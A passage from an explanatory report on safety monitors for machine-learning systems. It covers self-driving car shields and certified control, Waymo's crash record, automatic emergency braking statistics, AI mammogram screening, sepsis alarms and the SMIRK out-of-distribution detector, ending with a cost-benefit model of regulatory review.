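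The figures for normal traffic fit the explanation in the first example. Between the second and fifth versions, crashes that the monitor could prevent fell from 0.38 to about 0.17 per kilometre, while those it could not prevent stayed at about 0.12. The extra training mostly taught the network to avoid crashes that the monitor could already prevent.

Training made the car safer overall. With the monitor, the first version crashed 0.228 times per kilometre in normal traffic, nearly twice as often as the fifth. Retraining can appear to help or hurt, depending on which two versions you compare.

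The experiment also used a very bad driver. Even the best version crashed about once every three and a half kilometres without the monitor, so we can infer little from the results about a finished car. Terrosi and colleagues present them as proof that the effect can happen and make no claim about how common it is. They conclude that engineers have to test the actor and monitor together after every change to the learned part.

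That conclusion weakens one reason for leaving a planner ungraded under ISO 26262's decomposition rules. The maker hopes to verify a small checker once and then retrain the planner as often as it likes. Retraining doesn't invalidate the proof that the checker's code is correct, but it may invalidate the estimate of how many crashes the checker prevents.

### When the car changes

A monitor can also become unreliable because the vehicle changes. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, study "safety shields", monitors that replace an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. Their shield keeps the distance to an obstacle greater than

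$$\frac{m v^2}{2F},$$

where $m$ is the vehicle's mass, $v$ its speed towards the obstacle and $F$ its maximum braking force. Take a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h, with a braking force of 12,000 newtons. It needs 25 metres to stop. If worn brakes supply only 9,000 newtons, it needs 33 metres. A shield that still uses the old figure starts braking 25 metres away, and the car hits the obstacle at 36 km/h.

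In this case, a number that was correct when the engineers wrote it down has become wrong, though neither the shield's code nor the network it guards contains an error. Stolz and colleagues propose linking the shield to the engineers' other models of the vehicle, so that recording a new mass or braking force updates the shield automatically. If the network performs too poorly under the new shield, engineers retrain it. In a simulation with ten round obstacles, the method kept the safety guarantee valid when the system changed. The method depends on someone recording the change, which is easier when a brake is redesigned than when it wears out slowly.

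Engineers can also build in a margin by assuming weak brakes from the start. The shield then intervenes earlier than most cars need, so a margin wide enough for every possible change would make the car very cautious.

### Knowing where the pedestrian is

A monitor is easiest to keep simple when sensors measure everything it needs. In experiments by Nesti and colleagues, the monitor for a balancing pendulum needed only some angles and speeds. Jackson and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 777, where a second controller based on the control laws of the older 747 keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design. In both machines the controller is the complicated part, so a simpler one is easier to verify.

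In a self-driving car, perception is usually more complicated than the safety rules that depend on it. The rule "do not hit a pedestrian" is short, but a checker can't apply it without knowing where the pedestrian is. If the checker takes that information from the actor's network, it repeats the network's mistakes. If it uses its own network, engineers must verify a second learned component. If it uses simple code, it can detect only the hazards that simple code can recognise.

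Jackson and colleagues describe this as a choice between three properties. A monitor should be verifiable (small enough for engineers to prove correct), tolerant (intervening only when the car is really in danger) and sensitive (preventing collisions across a wide range of ordinary conditions). A verifiable monitor can be sensitive by never letting the car move, or tolerant by never intervening. The researchers argue that being both requires sophisticated perception, which makes the monitor too complex to verify.

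In snow, for example, a lidar beam can reflect off a snowflake. A simple monitor that brakes only when at least 10% of the readings come from something close could miss a motorcycle that blocks less than 10% of the view. A lower threshold would catch the motorcycle but would also make the car brake for ordinary snowfall. A program that separates snowflakes from solid objects solves the problem but adds much more code to verify.

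How much a simple monitor adds depends on where the machine works. Nesti and colleagues drove their rover along a laboratory corridor. Its lidar returned up to 300,000 points every tenth of a second. The safety software ignored everything above the rover's height and reduced the rest to three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees to each side. As an obstacle got closer, the monitor limited the rover to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stopped it. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within a tenth of a second.

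Three distances were enough because the rover had to stop for anything in its way. Even so, the researchers had to keep the side zones small, because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many false stops. On a street, a car constantly passes close to people and parked vehicles, and distance alone doesn't show which of them is about to move into its path.

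Jackson and colleagues argue from experience, without claiming a proof, that engineers can have only two of the three properties. Better sensors ease this trade-off. Lidar measures distance directly, so simple code can detect a solid object in the road without recognising what it is. The trade-off remains for hazards that shape and distance don't reveal, such as a red light or a child about to run into the road.

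### Evidence that a small program can check

Jackson and colleagues designed certified control to avoid this choice. The actor does the difficult perception and then has to prove to the monitor that its plan is safe. For a car driving straight ahead, it works like this:

1. The lidar signs each reading with a digital code, so that no other part of the system can alter or invent one.
2. The actor decides to continue and selects readings that show the road is clear.
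3. It sends the decision and the selected readings to the monitor. Together these form a "certificate".
4. The monitor checks the certificate. If it passes, the car continues, and otherwise the monitor stops it.

The design relies on an answer being easier to check than to find. Finding the factors of a very large number can take a long time, but anyone can confirm them by multiplying them together. The actor can use any method, including machine learning, to tell snowflakes from obstacles, because the monitor's check doesn't depend on which method the actor uses.

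The lidar monitor checks that every reading lies beyond the car's stopping distance, that the readings extend to the edges of the lane, and that the gaps between neighbouring readings are no larger than a set limit. An obstacle within the stopping distance that was wider and taller than the largest allowed gap would block at least one of the selected beams and make its reading too short. If all three checks pass, there is therefore no such obstacle.

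This argument also explains why the actor can safely leave out snowflakes. The monitor accepts the small gaps left by removing a few scattered readings, but removing the readings from a real obstacle leaves a hole that makes the certificate fail.

The team tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car. They dropped confetti in front of it to simulate snow, and the monitor accepted the certificate when the way ahead was clear. They then altered the actor so that it wrongly discarded thin obstacles, using plastic cables to represent fallen branches, and the monitor rejected the certificate. The monitor had 32 lines of code, which the researchers proved correct by hand. The actor's snow filter and the software libraries it used had 2,162. The filter contained no machine learning, so the difference would probably be larger for a real driving system.

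The prototype did not yet sign its lidar readings, so it could not detect when the actor supplied fake ones. In timing tests, a simple method signed and checked 100 readings in about 1.4 milliseconds, which suggests that speed would not be an obstacle.

### Lane lines are harder

The researchers also built a certificate for lane lines. The actor supplies a camera image and curves that mark its estimate of where the lines are. The monitor first checks that the curves are parallel and the right distance apart (12 feet on an American freeway). It then uses ordinary edge detection to check that the image has markings where the curves are.

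The monitor was tested on recorded drives from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that finds lane lines with a neural network. The monitor caught several errors, though openpilot corrected itself within a few seconds each time. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, too slow for a monitor that has to run ten times a second. The monitor also rejected good lane lines when the paint had faded or a queue of cars hid the markings.

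Some errors can pass both checks. A strip of sunlight on a concrete barrier can look just like a lane line to a camera. The team therefore added lidar readings to the certificate so the monitor could confirm that the line lay on the ground. In a test with one strip of tape on the floor and another on a raised platform, the monitor correctly rejected the pair. But it relied on the actor's estimate of where the ground was, because calculating the ground's position independently would have made the monitor too complex to verify easily.

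The lidar certificate is more convincing than the one for lane lines because a laser reading is physical evidence that nothing blocked the beam, while a painted line is a convention that someone has to interpret. The lidar certificate still has gaps. A paper bag and a rock of the same size leave the same hole in the readings, so the monitor would stop the car for both. A tall, thin pole could fit between the readings. Because the monitor evaluates each certificate separately, the evidence also doesn't include a pedestrian who is about to step into an empty lane.

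Jackson and colleagues also warn that the approach assumes the designers can explain why the actor's decisions are safe. That is a problem for end-to-end networks, such as the one in NVIDIA's driving software, which go from camera images to driving actions without listing the obstacles. The problem seems smaller for the lidar certificate, because the proof that the road is clear doesn't depend on the network's reasons for choosing its path. A separate program could therefore choose the readings after the network had chosen the path. A certificate would be much harder to produce for a decision such as whether to pull out in front of an approaching car, because the evidence would have to cover what the other driver will do.

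### The cost of braking for nothing

A monitor that checks the road ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it gives one false alarm in 100,000 checks, someone who drives an hour a day would get 0.36 false alarms an hour, or about 130 a year. Reducing this to one false alarm in 1,000 hours would require a rate of one in 36 million checks.

Real emergencies are much rarer. In the first example, the actor takes one unsafe action in 10,000 hours, and this monitor gives 3,600 false alarms in that time. After the actor is retrained, the monitor gives 18,000 false alarms for each unsafe action.

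False alarms can themselves cause harm. Mehmed and colleagues point out that the driver behind may not expect sudden braking on a clear road and may run into the car. Suppose each false alarm causes harm with probability $q$. If $u$ is the rate of unsafe actions, $m$ the share the monitor misses and $f$ the rate of false alarms, then

$$\text{rate of harm} = um + fq.$$

Without the monitor the rate would be $u$, so the monitor makes the car safer only if the harm from its false alarms, $fq$, is less than the harm it prevents, $u(1-m)$. Before retraining, the monitor prevents 99 harmful events in a million hours and gives 360,000 false alarms, so it does more good than harm if fewer than about one in 3,600 false alarms hurts someone. After retraining it prevents only 16 events, and the limit falls to one in 22,500. Improving the driver can therefore make a helpful monitor harmful, even if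 the monitor works exactly as before.

This calculation counts all harm equally, which somewhat understates the monitor's benefit. Being hit from behind is usually less serious than hitting a pedestrian, so a few extra minor collisions might be acceptable if they prevent a death.

One remedy is to brake only after several alarms in a row. At ten checks a second, waiting for three alarms instead of one delays braking by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 5.6 metres. This works well against random errors that last for a single check, but does little against a lasting error, such as mistaking a steel plate in the road for an obstacle, because the monitor will repeat it at the next check.

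The monitor in the simulation by Terrosi and colleagues gave false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of the safe moments it checked, far more than one in 100,000. At ten checks a second, that is 144 to 360 false alarms an hour. Many were probably repeated alarms about the same object, but a car that braked for even a tenth of them would be unusable. The researchers didn't let these alarms brake the car, so their results leave out any crashes that false braking would have caused. That is partly why they found that the monitor made every version of the car safer.

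They also describe another way a better actor could make the car less safe. A network might learn bold manoeuvres, such as slipping through a narrow gap, that it can complete safely without the monitor. The monitor would detect a car heading for an obstacle and brake hard partway through.

False alarms can also lead engineers to weaken the monitor, as with Uber's one-second delay in Tempe and Ford's decision not to brake for some stationary vehicles at high speed. Both measures reduced false alarms but also removed protection in a real emergency. How many hazards a product on sale misses therefore depends partly on how many false alarms its maker would accept.

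### Waymo's record

Simulations and model cars can show how a monitor might fail, but not how safe a real product is. The largest public record for a driving system that relies heavily on machine learning comes from Waymo, a taxi service whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

According to Waymo, its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer crashes over all the miles its cars drove. Crashes with serious or fatal injuries were 95% less common. These figures include crashes that other drivers caused.

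Police never hear about many minor crashes between human drivers, so for this comparison the company raised the human injury rate to allow for an estimated 32% that go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%. Crashes in which an airbag opened were also 82% less common, and the company did not correct that figure because no estimate exists of how many such crashes go unreported. The company also weighted the human figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

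An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller difference. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers did, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's rate was higher than that of human drivers. The 68% and 82% figures cover different kinds of crashes over different periods, so the gap between them doesn't show that either is wrong.

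The evidence on deaths is weaker because deaths are rare. Jackson and colleagues cite an estimate that a car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is below the human rate of about one death per 100 million miles. Waymo has driven nearly that far, but with several versions of its software, and the miles driven by older versions are only indirect evidence about the newest one.

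Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, where its cars have done less well. On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles restricted the company's permit after its cars repeatedly drove into active work zones. A widely shared video also showed one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). The department called the cars an "imminent hazard", reports *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* explains that the restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems.

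The order covers only California, but Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips in all five areas where it had offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the second such halt that year. Waymo's record on city streets is still good evidence about its driving there, but no one could have used it to predict these failures, because neither the human figures nor the comparison covered freeways.

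The work zones also show the limits of a simple monitor. A closed lane may be empty for a hundred metres. A monitor that only checks for obstacles would let the car drive there, just as it would let the car run a red light into an empty junction. To stop the car, the monitor would have to recognise cones and signs as a closure, which is again a perception problem.

We can't tell from these figures how much of Waymo's safety comes from monitoring. Waymo compares the whole car with human drivers and has no fleet without safety checks to compare it with, so its data give only the product in the formula. A rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles could come from an excellent driver whose monitor prevents almost nothing, or from a driver that would cause ten times as many crashes with a monitor that prevents 90% of them.

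The types of crash are weak evidence about false alarms. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the human figure, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below it, at 88 instead of an expected 169. Needless braking would cause more rear-end crashes, but the smaller reduction would be likely even without it, because a careful car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. The data on Waymo's site don't separate out the crashes in which its car was in front.

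To show how much the monitor adds to safety, Waymo would have to publish how often its safety checks overrule the driving software and how many of those interventions prevented a crash. It could estimate the second number much as Terrosi and colleagues did, by replaying recorded drives in a simulator with the checks turned off. This is harder in real traffic than it was for them, because the simulator has to predict what the other drivers would have done next.

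## What a learned monitor adds to safety

A monitor built from simple code can't recognize that a row of cones closes a lane. A learned monitor might, but nobody can verify it line by line, so the case for it depends on what happens when people use it. There is good evidence on learned monitors that watch a person at work, such as a driver or a radiologist. The evidence on those that watch a patient is mixed, and those that watch another learned component have mostly been studied in the laboratory.

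### Automatic braking on American roads

The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), a joint project of carmakers and NHTSA, has studied how automatic emergency braking affects crashes. Nine carmakers supplied equipment records for 98 million American vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023, and analysts matched these with police crash reports from 16 states. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) estimated that the braking reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 49%. Later that year, its *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) broke down the crashes by injury.

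The analysts relied on crash data alone to allow for how much people drove each car. They therefore compared the crashes that automatic braking should prevent, $R$, with crashes of a kind it can't affect, $C$, for cars with and without the system:

$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{R_{\text{with}}/C_{\text{with}}}{R_{\text{without}}/C_{\text{without}}}.$$

If cars without the system hit the vehicle ahead 100 times for every 100 unrelated crashes, and cars with it did so 51 times, the reduction is 49%. The analysts also adjusted for things like the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit. Newer cars crash less for other reasons too, so they subtracted a correction for models from 2020 onwards. These are the estimated reductions, with 95% confidence intervals:

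| What the car hit | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Serious or fatal injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle ahead | 49% (48.5–49.7) | 55% (54–57) | 42% (36–47) |
| A pedestrian, cyclist or similar | 8.5% (3.6–13.2), injury crashes only | 7.9% (2.1–13.3) | 10% (1.5–17.8) |

The reduction in crashes into the vehicle ahead rose from 46% for the oldest models to 52% for the newest. The reduction is smaller for the most serious crashes, probably because many happen at speeds too high for the brakes to stop the car in time.

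PARTS counted every car that left the factory with the system, whether or not the driver had switched it off, so a system that is left on may do better than these figures. The figures also include any drivers who watched the road less carefully because the car could brake for them, so over-reliance didn't cancel the benefit. But PARTS counted only crashes in which the equipped car did the hitting. It left out crashes in which the equipped car braked for nothing and was hit from behind.

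The 49% reduction can't all be attributed to machine learning, because PARTS did not sort the systems by how they detect obstacles, and radar with written rules can be enough to find a car ahead. Recognising a pedestrian in a camera image usually requires a trained network, and there the reduction is only 8.5%. Pedestrians are also harder to see and predict than cars, so the smaller figure doesn't mean that networks perform badly. Still, it is probably a better guide than the 49% to what a learned component adds.

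The same data on lane systems suggest that a monitor helps more when it can also act. PARTS found no significant reduction in road-departure crashes for cars that only warned the driver about leaving the lane. Cars that could also steer back into the lane had 5.3% fewer of these crashes, and 9.2% fewer with moderate or worse injuries.

### Mammograms in Sweden

The best evidence for a learned monitor in medicine comes from a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast screening programme. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists interpret the images, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains.

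The software therefore did more than monitor. It determined which women got a second reader, and most of the saving in work came from that. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises them alongside earlier results from the same trial:

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
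| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists had 44% fewer readings in the AI group, with no statistically significant increase in false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm.

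Some tumours would never have caused symptoms, so finding more cancers isn't necessarily good. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. These were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In the table, if the 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women found by screening without AI were 73.8% of the total, about 1.8 per 1,000 appeared before the next screening. With AI, the figure was about 1.6. So for every seven extra cancers found at screening, only about one fewer appeared before the next screening. The other six might have appeared years later or not at all.

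For the same reason, the rise in the share of cancers found is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if interval cancers had stayed at the old level, finding 6.4 cancers instead of 5.0 would have raised that share to about 78%, accounting for two-thirds of the improvement. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests that many were worth finding early. The trial still hasn't shown that fewer women die.

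The trial has shown that a learned monitor can safely take over some of a second radiologist's work, at least in this programme. It measured the software and the radiologists together, so its results already include the effect of any automation bias. That is reassuring after the experiments in which radiologists followed wrong suggestions.

A newer version of the software won't necessarily add more. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version from the trial with a later one on past mammograms. The later version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which screening had missed, the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%. The update made the software better at spotting cancers that radiologists already spot, but made no difference on the ones they missed. Those missed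 cancers matter more here because a monitor is meant to catch the actor's errors, although some of the tumours may not have been visible yet.

### Sepsis alarms

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. Its signs are easy to confuse with those of other illnesses, and each hour of delay in treatment can reduce survival by 8%, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. An alarm that recognised sepsis before doctors did would therefore be very useful.

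Epic's original sepsis alarm, which hundreds of hospitals used without FDA clearance, missed most cases of sepsis when University of Michigan researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. They published the results in 2021, and a press summary from NHLBI, a US government health institute, gives the main figures. The alarm went off in 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 67%. About one in eight of the stays it flagged involved sepsis.

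Epic defined sepsis differently, using billing codes. According to Medical Xpress' *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021), co-author Karandeep Singh said that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but he thought its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. He called for more regulatory oversight of such tools.

The alarm also relied on the suspicions of the doctors it was meant to help. One of its inputs was whether the patient had been given antibiotics, which usually means that a doctor already suspects an infection. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the alarm's accuracy on one measure was 87% over the whole hospital stay. This fell to 63% when only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis were used, and to 53% with only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The alarm had largely learned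 to recognise doctors' suspicion of sepsis, so it was least useful before they suspected it.

False alarms also caused problems. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained of too many. At another health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the alerts in 2023.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can tune to its own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems, and it beat the original at every site. In April 2026, a rival product from Bayesian Health became the first continuous AI sepsis monitor with FDA clearance. The agency's summary (FDA, 2026) describes a test at four hospitals.

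| | Epic, version 1 | Epic, version 2 | Bayesian Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of septic patients flagged | 33% | 60%, set by the researchers | 79% |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 12% | 13–26% | 19% |
| Share of all patients who had sepsis | 7% | 2–6% | 3% |

The comparison is rough because the three tests defined and timed sepsis differently. The test of Bayesian Health's monitor counted a flag near the onset of sepsis even if it came afterwards, whereas Wong and colleagues ignored any flag raised after the patient met the criteria. But both newer products are clearly better than the original. Keeping false alarms down is hard when only 3% of patients have sepsis.

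The 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, because Epic's second version gives unreliable scores in that time if the patient's blood count isn't back yet. These patients made up between 10% and 30% of septic patients, depending on the site. At Michigan, where the share was highest, counting them as missed would cut the proportion caught from 60% to 42%. The loss may matter less than it seems, since doctors are most likely to recognise sepsis unaided when it is obvious on arrival.

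The burden on staff is also heavier than the table suggests. Epic's software calculates a new score every 15 minutes, and the table counts a patient as caught if the score crosses the threshold once, but a nurse has to deal with every alert. Wong and colleagues found that hospitals would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that developed within the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the software ranked a septic patient above a non-septic one 86% of the time when results were counted by hospital stay. When they were counted by individual prediction, this fell to 62%, with about 24 false alerts for each true one.

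Bayesian Health's sepsis monitor issued 1,895 flags, of which 221 were correct. It flagged 185 of the 233 septic patients and missed the other 48. The study aimed for a 95% confidence interval entirely above 80% for the share of septic patients flagged, but the interval ran from 74% to 85%. The FDA still cleared the monitor, citing its overall performance and its similarity to an earlier product. That product makes a single prediction about patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis, an easier task than monitoring everyone in the hospital. Bayesian Health also has a plan for tracking the monitor's performance after sale.

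Wong and colleagues didn't test whether these alarms save lives. An earlier study of the system behind Bayesian Health's monitor found that patients were 18% less likely to die when doctors responded promptly to its alerts, according to Medical Device Network. But response times weren't randomized. Doctors may have responded fastest on well-staffed wards, or to patients with the clearest symptoms, and either could affect survival. The result is encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence than the Swedish trial.

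### A detector of unfamiliar inputs

A learned component is least reliable when it meets something unlike its training data. Engineers can add a second learned component that looks for such inputs and overrules the first when it finds one. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published an unusually complete example. SMIRK is an open-source system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator, on a clear day on a country road with at most one person in view. It works like this:

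1. Radar detects an object, and ordinary code calculates the time to a collision.
2. If that is under four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian.
3. If it finds one, a second network checks whether that part of the image resembles the training images.
4. Written rules reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air.
5. If everything agrees, ordinary code applies the brakes fully.

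The second network is an autoencoder. It squeezes the picture down to about a thirtieth of its size and then tries to rebuild it. Because it learned to do this mostly with pictures of pedestrians, it rebuilds pedestrians well and other things badly. If $x_i$ is the value of one point in the original picture and $x'_i$ its value in the rebuilt one, the error over all $n$ points is

$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

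When $E$ is above 0.004, SMIRK treats the object as unfamiliar and doesn't brake for it. The team first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This looked promising for detecting nightfall or thick fog, but a box in the road changed the total error too little. Giving the autoencoder only the area around the supposed pedestrian worked better.

Independent engineers then tested both networks on simulated people and objects that neither had seen in training:

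| | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| False detections within 80 metres | 330 (0.21% of images) | 23 (0.015%) |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 metres | 165 (0.18% of images) | 2,927 (3.2%) |

The project allowed false detections in at most 0.1% of images, and SMIRK met that limit only with the detector. The detector added nine misses for each false detection it removed, though total misses stayed well below the project's limit of 7% of nearby pedestrians. Only about half of the original false detections were objects. The rest were children around whom the network had drawn a box of the wrong size, and braking for them would have been right.

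Most of the extra misses involved one of the three pedestrians in the test images. The detector added 2,546 misses for a male construction worker, 203 for a child and 13 for a businesswoman. The training images contained no construction workers, so the detector probably added these misses because his clothes looked unfamiliar. It measures only unfamiliarity, not whether the unfamiliar object is a pedestrian.

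The misses also tended to cluster. Within 80 metres, 2.3% of five-image sequences had two or more misses, compared with about 0.3% if the same number of misses had been scattered at random. Waiting for another image therefore helps less than it would if misses were random. Even so, in 25 complete simulated drives towards a pedestrian, four of them with the construction worker, SMIRK braked every time and avoided a collision in 23.

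Whether this trade is a good one depends on what happens after a rejection. In SMIRK, the driver is still in charge and can brake. The team judged that a driver could do little about sudden, unnecessary braking, which gave the team a reason to accept more misses. In a driverless car, nobody would be there to catch those misses, so it would make more sense to slow down for an unfamiliar object than to ignore it.

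### Shared data and shared blind spots

SMIRK's detector checks only the pedestrians that the main network has already identified, so it can reduce false braking but not the number of pedestrians missed. It also has to be switched off within 10 metres, because the training images contained few people that close and it could not reliably tell them from cylinders.

Borg and colleagues trained the two networks on the same images. Adding construction workers to those images would probably help both networks, but a mistake in the images would also affect both. If someone labelled a few hundred roadside posts as people, the main network would learn to brake for posts, and the detector would learn to treat posts as normal. The mistake would not affect the radar, but the radar could only confirm that something was there.

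Even with perfect labels, such a detector has trouble with inputs that look familiar but mean something different. It would probably not flag a life-size photograph of a pedestrian on the back of a bus, because the photograph closely resembles the training images. Epic's first sepsis alarm had a similar problem because it relied partly on evidence from the doctors it was supposed to alert.

The simulator is another reason for caution, because the only objects on its road besides people were cubes and pyramids. SMIRK's detector rejected all of these in the tests, but they are easy to tell from people. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the value of their negative examples. Real roads can also have statues, scarecrows and people in costume. No one can list every unfamiliar object, so a good score on one set is weak evidence of how the detector will handle others.

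### The price of waiting

Rules that make learned monitors expensive can lead to more deaths. Most cars with automatic braking on American roads got it before any mandate, and they hit the vehicle ahead half as often as cars without it. If makers had first needed the evidence that aviation authorities ask for, they would have sold many of those cars without automatic braking. The EU's safety-component tests could have the same effect, since they can add duties for a maker that offers an optional warning.

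The opposing argument is that people come to trust a monitor whether or not it is reliable. Hospitals bought Epic's first sepsis alarm, which missed two-thirds of cases at the University of Michigan. A hospital that trusted it might have cut back on other checks.

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Let $p$ be the chance that a new monitor helps, $B$ the lives it would then save each year, and $H$ the lives it would cost each year if it does harm. A review delays it by $D$ years. Without the review, a harmful monitor would stay in use for $L$ years before anyone noticed and removed it. If the review reliably identifies harmful monitors, it saves more lives than it costs when

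$$(1-p)\,H\,L > p\,B\,D.$$

Suppose a monitor has an 80% chance of saving ten lives a year and a 20% chance of causing five deaths a year. Delaying it for a one-year review would lead to eight deaths on average that it could have prevented. The review would prevent more deaths than that only if a harmful monitor would otherwise stay in use for more than eight years.

Weak monitors can stay in use for years. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and an outside test reported poor results three years later. Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 health organisations were still using the model in August 2025. The case shows how slowly customers replace a product after bad results, though it isn't a clear example of harm, because nobody has shown that the model killed anyone.

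One of three things that make early approval safer is that the old safeguards keep working. A driver with automatic braking still has brakes and a reason to use them, so $H$ is small. In the Swedish trial, by contrast, most women had one radiologist instead of two, so it was right to ask for a randomised trial before making that change everywhere.

A learned monitor also helps more when its false alarms do little damage. An unnecessary recall after a mammogram frightens the patient and takes up the clinic's time, but it doesn't make the next radiologist less careful. By contrast, a sepsis alarm that is usually wrong leads clinicians to pay less attention to it, and a car that brakes for a false alarm can cause a crash.

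The most important condition may be that failures become known, because this shortens $L$. Interval cancers appear in medical records within a couple of years. Police record crashes, and researchers can compare cars with and without automatic braking. Failures to detect sepsis are harder to identify, since researchers have to agree on who had it and when it began. For a detector of unfamiliar inputs, engineers can count failures only on the kinds of unfamiliar input they thought to test.

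On these grounds, the case for light regulation is strong for automatic braking and fairly weak for detectors like SMIRK's. Sepsis alarms fall in between, and the American system for them has some of the disadvantages of both approaches. Many such tools have run without FDA review, according to MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health's Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026). The company that did seek clearance waited almost 14 months, from March 2025 to April 2026, according to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). The wait may not have caused many deaths, because several health systems were already using the company's technology. But a company choosing between the two routes would have had little reason to seek clearance.

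Running a monitor silently first is an easy way to learn more about it before anyone depends on it. Google's mammogram-reading system ran this way at 12 sites in Britain, reading 9,266 cases without influencing care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the live images differed enough from the earlier ones that the team had to reset the threshold for flagging a case as suspicious.

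Silent testing has to come early, before hospitals depend on the alarm. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions of Epic's alarm in the background, but the hospitals already used them for patient care and couldn't turn the alerts off. Silent testing also can't show whether nurses will respond to an alarm. To find that out, a hospital could turn on the alerts in randomly chosen wards and compare how many patients die there and in the other wards.
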